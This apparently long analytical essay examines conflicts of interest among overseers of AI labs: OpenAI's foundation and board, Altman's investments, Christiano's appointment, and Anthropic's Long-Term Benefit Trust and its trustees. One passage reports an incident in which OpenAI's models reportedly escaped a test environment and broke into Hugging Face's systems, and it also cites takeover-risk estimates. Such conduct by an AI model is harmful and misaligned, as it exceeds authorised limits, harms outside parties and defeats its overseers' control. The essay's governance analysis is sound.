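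A shared belief is a poor predictor of how someone will vote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Yet prominent safety researchers now oppose the company. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people, including a former Anthropic researcher, protested outside its headquarters. Anthropic replied that it wants to show a company can build AI carefully and still succeed. Two people who both fear a catastrophe could therefore disagree about a release, because one believes a careful lab should stay ahead and the other believes nobody should build the model. The belief alone is not a conflict under Bero and Grundy's test of a predictable direction.

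An overseer's network can still put pressure on them. *Beyond Money*, an article on doctors who refuse treatments for reasons of conscience, argues that moral convictions may bias people more than money does, partly because they bring recognition from others who share them. An overseer might fear losing friends or a chance at a job because of a vote. A policy can address this pressure by asking about close friendships and job talks, without asking which movement people belong to.

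### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

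Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for government licences that entrenched OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had links to both companies. At the time, its officer Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and one of Anthropic's trustees was Jason Matheny, head of RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. Both men have since left their Anthropic posts.

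Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that financial motives drove the organisation, its funders or its grantees. He said Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Politico found a 2022 document saying the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, but expected no particular worldview from them. Senate offices replied that the senators made their own decisions.

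Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures Foundation gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Their share could be higher, because two of the other large funders pass on gifts from many donors.

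Politico's report is better evidence of a financial tie than of a shared view among the fellows. An outside funder with a policy interest paid for fellows who helped senators with bills, but the article does not show that any fellow changed a bill to please the funder.

Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported on a similar programme in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices, with about 35% of the funding coming from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme and asked friends at the companies to contribute. He said he had acted on his own initiative, and the association said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked.

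Stretton also objected to this programme, which is consistent. If anything, the companies' interest was more direct, since the fellows could influence laws on the products they sell. But a complete ban on outside fellows would deprive Congress of technical expertise, and it has few experts of its own. Offices could publish who pays each fellow and keep fellows from working on provisions on which their funders have taken a position.

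### How candid Anthropic was about its links

In a 2025 Wired article, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and did not identify with the term, which she thought was somewhat outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization".

Critics, including some in the movement, called these answers evasive. Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy. Her brother Dario and Askell were early signers of a giving pledge popular among effective altruists. Zach Robinson, then an Anthropic trustee, ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Defenders answered that a pledge from more than ten years earlier doesn't oblige anyone to call themselves an effective altruist for life, and that two short quotations can't describe a company's history.

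Amodei can truthfully reject the label, but a reader who saw only the quotations would underestimate how closely the company and the movement were connected. For a conflict of interest policy, the label matters much less than the facts behind it. A register that lists Karnofsky's job, Robinson's post and any grants to the trustees' employers would give a board the information it needs.

### Campaign groups with industry money

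AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which names both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these groups were super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. The super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z wanted to block state AI rules, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026).

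Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote an AI regulation bill in New York and lost his primary.

An overseer who earned fees from either network has the same kind of tie as one who works for a charity that campaigns for a pause, and the register should show both. Because the source of the money can be hard to trace, the overseer should name the campaign as well as the company that paid. Leading the Future, for example, routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to the same analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to a request for comment.

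Employees may not share their employer's politics. Pho and Waldron (2026) found, in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, that some OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, even though the company's president, Greg Brockman, opposed him. It would be wrong to assume that a former OpenAI engineer who now evaluates models shares Brockman's views.

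Labs also lobby directly. A draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised how much state law it would override. An overseer who helped write that bill should not later decide, on the lab's behalf, whether its testing rules are strict enough.

### A test based on what the person could lose

A policy can apply the same test to everyone by checking whether they have accepted a payment, taken on an obligation or made a public commitment that would leave them worse off under one outcome. A trustee who merely thinks labs should slow down has no conflict under this test, and neither does a colleague who thinks they should speed up. Either would have one after accepting a salary from a group campaigning on the decision, or after promising to support such a group.

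Public commitments are harder to judge, because almost any published opinion is slightly embarrassing to reverse. Someone who has written that AI is dangerous can still find a particular model safe. But a public promise to resign if the lab releases that model takes away this freedom, because a release would force the overseer to leave or break the promise. A promise to uphold the lab's stated purpose is not a conflict, because the overseer already has a duty to do that.

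Someone who designed a safety test and has publicly vouched for it is a harder case. Admitting that the test missed a danger could damage their reputation, but they may understand the test better than anyone else. They could explain the results and let someone else make the decision, as a grant investigator could when a friend has applied.

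## OpenAI's foundation and board

OpenAI's board has dealt with most of the ties discussed so far, including a funder's board seat, a director's family ties, links to rival companies and a director's published criticism of the lab. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a single nonprofit board controlled all its work until October 2025. That board now runs the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of a separate company. Most directors sit on both boards.

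### A grant that came with a board seat

When Open Philanthropy recommended its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He later said Open Philanthropy wanted the seat so it could help with governance at a crucial early stage. The grant page disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Paul Christiano and her brother Dario, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy.

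The disclosure did not settle how Karnofsky should behave as an OpenAI director. He owed loyalty to OpenAI while running its funder, and these roles could conflict if, for example, OpenAI wanted a second grant. He also supervised an organisation that employed his future brother-in-law and later his wife, Daniela Amodei. Under the tax rules for public charities, OpenAI could not have claimed the presumption that her pay was reasonable if he had helped approve it.

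Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, after the Amodeis and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Recusal would have been impractical because nearly everything a lab's board discusses can affect a rival lab, so he would have missed most of the meetings.

### Directors with ties to other AI companies

Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts between his board seat and his investments in AI companies. He had co-founded one of them, the chatbot developer Inflection AI, about a year earlier. That conflict began when Inflection started work on a competing product and ended when he resigned.

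Shivon Zilis's colleagues knew less about her position. She joined the board in 2020 after working for several companies run by Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk later sued OpenAI, and Local News Matters (2026) reported her testimony at the trial. After Musk left the board, she had asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly to keep information flowing", and he said she should. She had twins with him in 2021, and they agreed to keep his paternity secret. She told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her it was about to publish the story. The board considered the matter and let her stay.

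In effect the board granted a waiver, but a year late and without publishing its reasons. Section 208, the federal conflict law, would not have treated Musk's interests as hers, because they were not married. She would still have had to consider, in matters that affected him, the federal rule on the appearance of a conflict.

Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was on the board. Gold's *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* reports evidence that she was a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until he started his own AI company in 2023. Both accounts could be accurate, because she could have passed on messages without revealing board business. She voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which Musk now calls a breach of OpenAI's charitable purpose, so that vote does not look like a favour to him. She left the board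 the same year.

Adam D'Angelo has stayed on the board. He runs Quora, whose Poe service gives subscribers access to chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals. Quora is therefore OpenAI's customer, and it became something of a competitor in November 2023, when OpenAI let users build their own chatbots. The tie was public. An ordinary recusal rule would keep him out of decisions about Quora's contracts and about OpenAI features that compete with Poe. It might not have kept him out of the vote to dismiss Altman later that month, because nobody could predict how a new chief executive would affect Quora.

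### Helen Toner's paper

Toner joined the board in late 2021. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had helped found with a $55 million grant, and she had once worked for Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of how easily users could bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's products. It also compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman asked to speak to her. According to her testimony, he was concerned about the paper's content at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI.

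Toner's duties could clash, because her university expected candid research and OpenAI expected loyalty. But as a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, she owed that loyalty to its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, so criticising OpenAI's products was not disloyal in itself. Using confidential board information would have been disloyal, but the criticism she cited was already public. A good policy would have required her to show the board the paper before publication and stay out of any discussion of how OpenAI should respond. Her employer's funding also belongs in a register of interests, though it is weak evidence of bias because the link to Anthropic is indirect. Open Philanthropy funded the research centre, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic.

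Altman also had a conflict, because a chief executive has an interest in who supervises him. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that Altman misled a colleague into thinking McCauley wanted Toner removed. A chief executive with a complaint about a director can take it to the chair or a committee, but lobbying other directors for a removal raises a conflict of interest even when the complaint is fair.

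The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Toner said the reasons included his lack of "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight. Altman returned within days, after employees threatened to resign, and Toner, McCauley and a third director left the board. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the episode for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The dispute over the paper was at most one part of that loss of trust.

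### The 2024 policy and Altman's investments

OpenAI published those findings in March 2024 and also announced, in one line of a list of improvements, that it was "strengthening" its conflict of interest policy. Tong and Tiwary (2024) noted that the board provided few details. More than two years later, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for all of OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015. It also asked for a briefing on an audit committee that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the new board had set up to review the conflicts of directors and officers, including Altman's.

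The House letter drew on newspaper reports about Altman's personal investments. The trial soon produced firmer figures. He held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). They included $633 million in Stripe, which makes payment software, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Three of the deals came up in detail:

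| Company | Altman's stake | Deal with OpenAI | His part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy, which is developing fusion power | $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement for future energy | Asked the board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it; says he recused himself from the 2024 deal "on both sides" |
| Reddit | Over $600 million when it listed in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | Content partnership, May 2024 | Took part in negotiations with others present; the board approved the final terms |
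| Cerebras, a chip maker | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal | Musk's lawyer questioned him about it; Reuters does not report his reply |

Altman took part in negotiating the $200 million Reddit deal, so what he called "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal" was closer to a waiver with conditions. The waiver may have been defensible. According to GeekWire, Altman said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. Still, a 10% rise in Reddit's share price would have earned him about $60 million, and someone else could have negotiated after a briefing from him.

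The difficulty with Helion arose before Altman and Brockman recused themselves. Zilis testified that both disclosed their interests to the board and did not vote, but that the proposal still seemed "super out of left field" compared with other deals. A federal official with such an interest who vouched for Helion and then abstained would already have broken section 208, but the IRS's sample policy would have let Altman make a presentation before leaving the room.

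The House letter cites a report that Altman proposed a further OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value, which Reuters puts at $5.4 billion. If Altman's $1.7 billion stake is based on that earlier value, the same shares would be worth about $11 billion on paper at the new price. OpenAI's own investment would have set the new price, so the directors approving such a deal should get an independent valuation.

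Directors also need to be independent of the person whose deal they are judging. Brockman, who sat on the board until November 2023, owns stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund, according to the House letter. He could not have been a disinterested judge of Altman's transactions, even when he had no money in the company involved.

OpenAI is still private, so the SEC's Item 404 does not yet require it to disclose these deals. If it lists its shares, it would probably have to disclose the Helion deal, since Altman seems to own close to a third of Helion. It might not have to disclose the Cerebras deal, because Item 404 generally excludes an interest that consists only of shares in the other company, as long as the lab's insiders together own less than 10% of that company. This is a reasonable filter for investors, but the board should still know about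 the Cerebras shares, particularly as *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company, states that Brockman and D'Angelo also own some. The review puts the Cerebras contract at $20 billion.

Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run. He rejected Musk's claims of self-dealing. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk owns a competitor and wanted Altman removed, which is a reason for caution about his lawyers' framing, but the holdings come from a court document and the accounts of who recused themselves come from sworn testimony.

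### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. Both agreed on conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets them out in full, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a parallel statement of no objection. These conditions bear most directly on conflicts of interest:

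- The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, and within a year one more foundation director must serve on that board only.
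- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, as judged by the company's own board.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each.
- OpenAI must have "robust" conflict of interest policies.

The mission-only condition is unusual for a public benefit corporation. It makes the mission the only primary interest in safety decisions, so a director who delays a risky model need not weigh the shareholders' losses. The director may still care about those losses, though, and the condition applies only if someone classifies the decision as one about safety. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, regretted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the condition does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying.

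The last condition is the weakest. The agreement does not specify what the policies must contain or require OpenAI to publish them.

The foundation's power over the company's board is also limited. Not For Private Gain points out that other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. A director who put the mission first at great cost to investors might be removed.

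### Nine people with two duties

After the latest appointments, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Their duties to the two organizations often agree, but can conflict when the foundation has to decide whether to remove a company director, sell some of its shares or demand more staff from the company. If every director who sits on both boards stepped aside from such a decision, two people would be left to make it. The attorneys general chose training, which may help directors notice a conflict but does not require them to step aside.

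Overlap between the two boards lets the foundation's directors learn first-hand what the company is doing, without having to rely on summaries from the executives they supervise. But it also means nine directors would be judging their own work.

Many directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six among the ten foundation directors in place before September. Altman's ties are through his investments and D'Angelo's are through Quora. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data centre fund. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY run financial companies that buy OpenAI's products. Both men joined the two boards in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

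A stock exchange might well accept the directors whose companies are OpenAI customers as independent. Nasdaq's test compares what a director's company pays the lab with 5% of the lab's revenue, which for OpenAI is hundreds of millions of dollars. The test does not measure how much the customer depends on the lab. Losing access to OpenAI's models would be an inconvenience for a large bank like Vince's but might be a serious problem for a chatbot company like Taylor's, so Taylor's tie deserves more attention. OpenAI could deal with it by keeping Taylor out of decisions on prices and access for companies like his.

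The foundation itself has a large financial interest in OpenAI. At the end of 2025, its OpenAI shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 10% fall in the value of the shares would cost it about 340 times what it gave away in 2025. It also holds a warrant that gives it more stock if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the safety committee. The incentive is weaker because the money would go to charity rather than to the directors, but directors may sincerely believe that a bigger endowment serves humanity.

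### Zico Kolter's seat

Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and sits only on the foundation's board. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. He therefore knows the company's plans but has no duties to its shareholders. Until September 2026 he was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so every other member of his committee also had duties to the company.

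He testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. It would be more informative if OpenAI disclosed which models were delayed and for how long, since a two-day wait for a test result matters much less than a refusal.

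### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to Kolter's committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both the foundation's board and the company's, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his seat met the condition for a second director who serves only the foundation. But the agreement refers to "one current" foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. On that reading, an existing director would have had to give up a company seat. The condition was meant to add another person with a single duty, and Christiano's appointment does that.

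His earlier posts would fill several rows of a register:

| Role | Dates | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Head of alignment research at OpenAI | 2017 to 2021 | Former colleagues; any shares he kept |
| Founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | Founded 2021 | Its main funders, if he still has a role there |
| Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 to April 2024 | Helped to oversee a rival |
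| Senior technical advisor at the US government's AI testing centre | Current, according to the foundation | The centre evaluates OpenAI's models and its rivals' |

The foundation's announcement did not mention the Anthropic post. That post ended 29 months before his appointment, which is outside the federal one-year rule but within a three-year lookback. Nothing suggests that it biases him, and an overseer who has seen how two labs work may be more useful. He would still have duties of confidentiality to Anthropic. A line about the post in the announcement would have saved readers from having to find the connection themselves.

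The published recusal covers only his government job. The foundation states in a footnote that, as a government advisor, he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. Including all evaluations is sensible because a harsh evaluation of a rival could help OpenAI. It is less clear whether he may work on testing standards for every large lab, which would affect OpenAI and a handful of others. Section 208 would treat the foundation's financial interest in such a matter as his own if the effect on its finances were direct and predictable.

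The foundation has not published matching terms for Christiano's work at OpenAI. The committee may have to discuss what to tell the government about a dangerous model, or how to respond to an unfavourable government test, and he could hold confidential information from the government. The simplest rule would keep him out of OpenAI's dealings with the testing centre while he advises the centre. Recusal in both directions would also partly address suspicions, reported by Financial News (2026), that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation.

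Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%, and that he argued labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

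These views do not give him a conflict under a test based on what he could lose. He has not promised to vote a certain way or to resign if OpenAI keeps training. By saying he speaks as a private citizen, he makes clear whose view he is giving, but he holds the same opinions in committee meetings. The foundation knew his views when it appointed him and said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Toner had published much milder criticism three years earlier.

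### The critics' assessment and OpenAI's answers

In a September report written before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments from the restructuring. It judged that OpenAI was meeting five and presumed it was meeting another eight. It called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three: deciding safety matters based only on the mission, giving the foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. It could not tell whether OpenAI was meeting the commitment on conflict-of-interest policies, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policy or confirmed who sat on the committees that were supposed to apply it.

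The evidence for the three criticisms varies in strength. On resources, the coalition found no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company, and the foundation was still looking for an executive director in mid-2026 (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). This is a fair reason for concern because the committee must judge highly technical evidence. On independence, the coalition accepts that Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the disagreement is about how much a commercial tie should count.

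The claim about safety decisions rests mainly on an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The coalition argues that the attack was foreseeable and asks whether anyone told the safety committee about earlier warning signs. However, poor monitoring could explain the security failure as easily as directors putting revenue first. Minutes or a timeline from the committee would help to distinguish the two.

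OpenAI has responded to some of this by giving the safety committee oversight of its investigation into the incident and pausing some training while it improved its safeguards. Christiano then became the second foundation-only director, about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed that as the "bare minimum" because nine directors still serve on both boards.

In May, Taylor was asked in testimony whether the foundation had staff working on AI safety research. He replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The researchers do work at the company, but the coalition objected that his answer left out the foundation's duty to oversee them. The coalition also asked OpenAI to publish which directors it considers independent, the standard it uses, and how directors on both boards have handled conflicts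 between their duties.

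## Anthropic's trust and board

OpenAI's foundation owns a large stake in the company it oversees, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, elects most of the company's directors but has no share in the profits, and its trustees are a separate body from the board. Trustees therefore don't judge their own work as directors, and the trust loses no money if a product is delayed. This design does less to address conflicts from the trustees' other jobs, which have mostly been at charities, think tanks and universities.

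### Four seats for the trust, three for the founders

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four of them, and stockholders elect the other three in a vote that the seven co-founders control. Anthropic set out the classes of stock in its October 2026 registration statement:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | None |
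| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors | None |
| A | Public and other investors | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Class F is a single share and that selling more Class A stock doesn't dilute its 50.1%. The founders have to vote the share together. If a majority of the continuing founders can't agree, its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

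The trust gained its majority in stages. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors. According to Zinner, it gained the right to four of seven seats in February 2026, though one of the four needs an additional approval.

The trust can lose its majority on the board when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026 and still had no successor on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote, so for more than four months he would have had the deciding vote whenever the two groups split. The post presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest, but it does not identify one.

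### How trustees get and keep their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees have since chosen their own successors. According to Zinner's summary of the rules in the November final prospectus, a majority of the trustees appoints each new trustee after notifying the board's nominating committee. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus.

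Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views. They regard the one-year term as a way for trustees to reassess one another regularly. The one-year term could also make trustees cautious, since anyone who wants another year needs the support of colleagues who have just heard the company's views.

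When Anthropic announced the economist Ben Bernanke as a new trustee in July 2026, it said that trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and receive pay only for their time and service. It did not say how much they are paid. The amount matters because pay can create dependence even without shares. A fee of $20,000 a year would mean little to most heads of large organisations, but many people would be reluctant to lose $500,000.

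Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. Neither its 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' article contains a rule on when a trustee must step aside, how to remove one mid-term, or whether a trustee's employer may accept money from a founder or investor. Days before the October filing, Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal called the trust opaque and said its terms were undisclosed. Bilanz republished his article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The LessWrong post urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust can appoint as directors.

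Publishing the trust's conflict rules and a yearly count of recusals would reveal no trade secrets. The trust already writes a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly review of the company's progress towards its stated purpose, and could include the count there.

### Who can overrule the trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. Trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. Trustees and directors could also agree on one, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this third way a "failsafe". They add that the company, or stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can enforce the trust's terms.

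*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, criticised the failsafe and the secrecy around it. It mainly objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders are most likely to use the failsafe to override the trust when it is costing them money, which is also when the public would most want the trust to hold firm.

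In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely, and the trust to take over only if enough founders leave.

The case for an override is stronger than its critics usually admit, because trustees choose their own successors. Without an override, nobody outside the trust could replace trustees who had become incompetent or fallen under someone's influence. Anthropic also called the trust an experiment and said it was rare to get such a design right on the first try. It hoped to make the structure hard to undo without making mistakes permanent. Whether it succeeded depends on the size of the supermajority and who counts towards it, and neither the 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' article gives a figure.

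The override may also limit the harm a conflicted trustee could do, since a biased vote matters less if the trust is as weak as the essay suggests. But the trust still picks four directors in the ordinary course of business. It can also request any information reasonably related to its purpose, although the company may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidential information. A trustee who wanted to please a founder could choose agreeable directors and ask few questions, without having to win a fight with stockholders.

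### What financial disinterest leaves out

Having no financial stake in the lab is a safeguard because shares in a fast-growing lab could be worth a lot. The table lists the other ties that a register should include for each trustee since 2023. Open Philanthropy appears often, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

| Trustee | Main post while on the trust | Service | Tie to record |
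|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a think tank | 2023 | Open Philanthropy grants to RAND; RAND's work on AI policy |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 | Open Philanthropy grants to the centre |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a health charity | 2023 to January 2026 | Open Philanthropy grants to the charity |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 | Open Philanthropy grants to both |
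| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023; chair | One of the first managers of Anthropic's public benefit fund |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since 2025 | Open Philanthropy grants to the think tank |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank | January to August 2026 | Became an Anthropic executive |
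| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank | Since July 2026 | Will contribute to Anthropic's economic research |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard physics professor | Since October 2026 | Helped Harvard obtain Anthropic's models |

At least four of the first five trustees led organisations that Open Philanthropy had funded. The table doesn't show how much each organisation depended on the money. RAND spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so it could lose a few million without much trouble. The Centre for Effective Altruism relied on Open Philanthropy far more, which makes Robinson's tie the most significant of the four.

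None of these grants gave a trustee a stake in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy was separate from the company. The tie is a reason to ask, for example, whether a grant was up for renewal when the trust elected a director, but it is not evidence that anyone voted badly.

Shah's position needs attention now because, as chair of the trust, he helps choose directors who supervise Dario and Daniela Amodei, and he is also due to manage a very large charitable fund alongside them. His charity works on global health, which such a fund might well support. Anthropic could defend the overlap by arguing that someone from the trust may keep the fund closer to the company's stated purpose than the founders would alone. At a minimum, Shah should take no part in decisions about grants to his charity. A trustee who doesn't work beside the founders would be better placed to lead the trust's reviews of how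 they run the company.

### Leaving because of outside work

Three people left the trust or the board in 2023 and 2024 for work that touched on AI policy. Matheny left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted to pre-empt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. A think tank that advises governments on AI rules may have to recommend a rule that costs Anthropic money or handicaps its rivals. Matheny could have recused himself at RAND, but as its chief executive he would have struggled to avoid one of its most prominent subjects.

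Christiano left in April 2024, before taking a job at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. His was the clearest case because the institute was going to evaluate models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a person who helps choose a company's directors shouldn't also help the government test its products. Section 208 would probably have forced him to choose between the two roles anyway, because it covers organisations that an official serves as a trustee.

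Both men handled the conflict properly by leaving, but Anthropic was slow to tell the public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* first inferred from a news article that Matheny was still a trustee, and was later corrected to say that he had left months earlier. It also criticized the trust for losing its two AI safety experts and not replacing either of them by the end of May 2024.

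The delay left only Bahl, Robinson and Shah as trustees until Fontaine joined in 2025. All three ran charities, and any two of them made a majority. If a decision had affected a donor to two of their charities and those two had recused themselves, one trustee would have had to decide alone.

Luke Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024. He worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic said he was stepping down to focus on that work. There is a good case that he had no conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy's stated aim was to make advanced AI safer, Anthropic's charter commits its directors to much the same aim, and a policy grant would not have enriched him. Holding both jobs may only have left him short of time.

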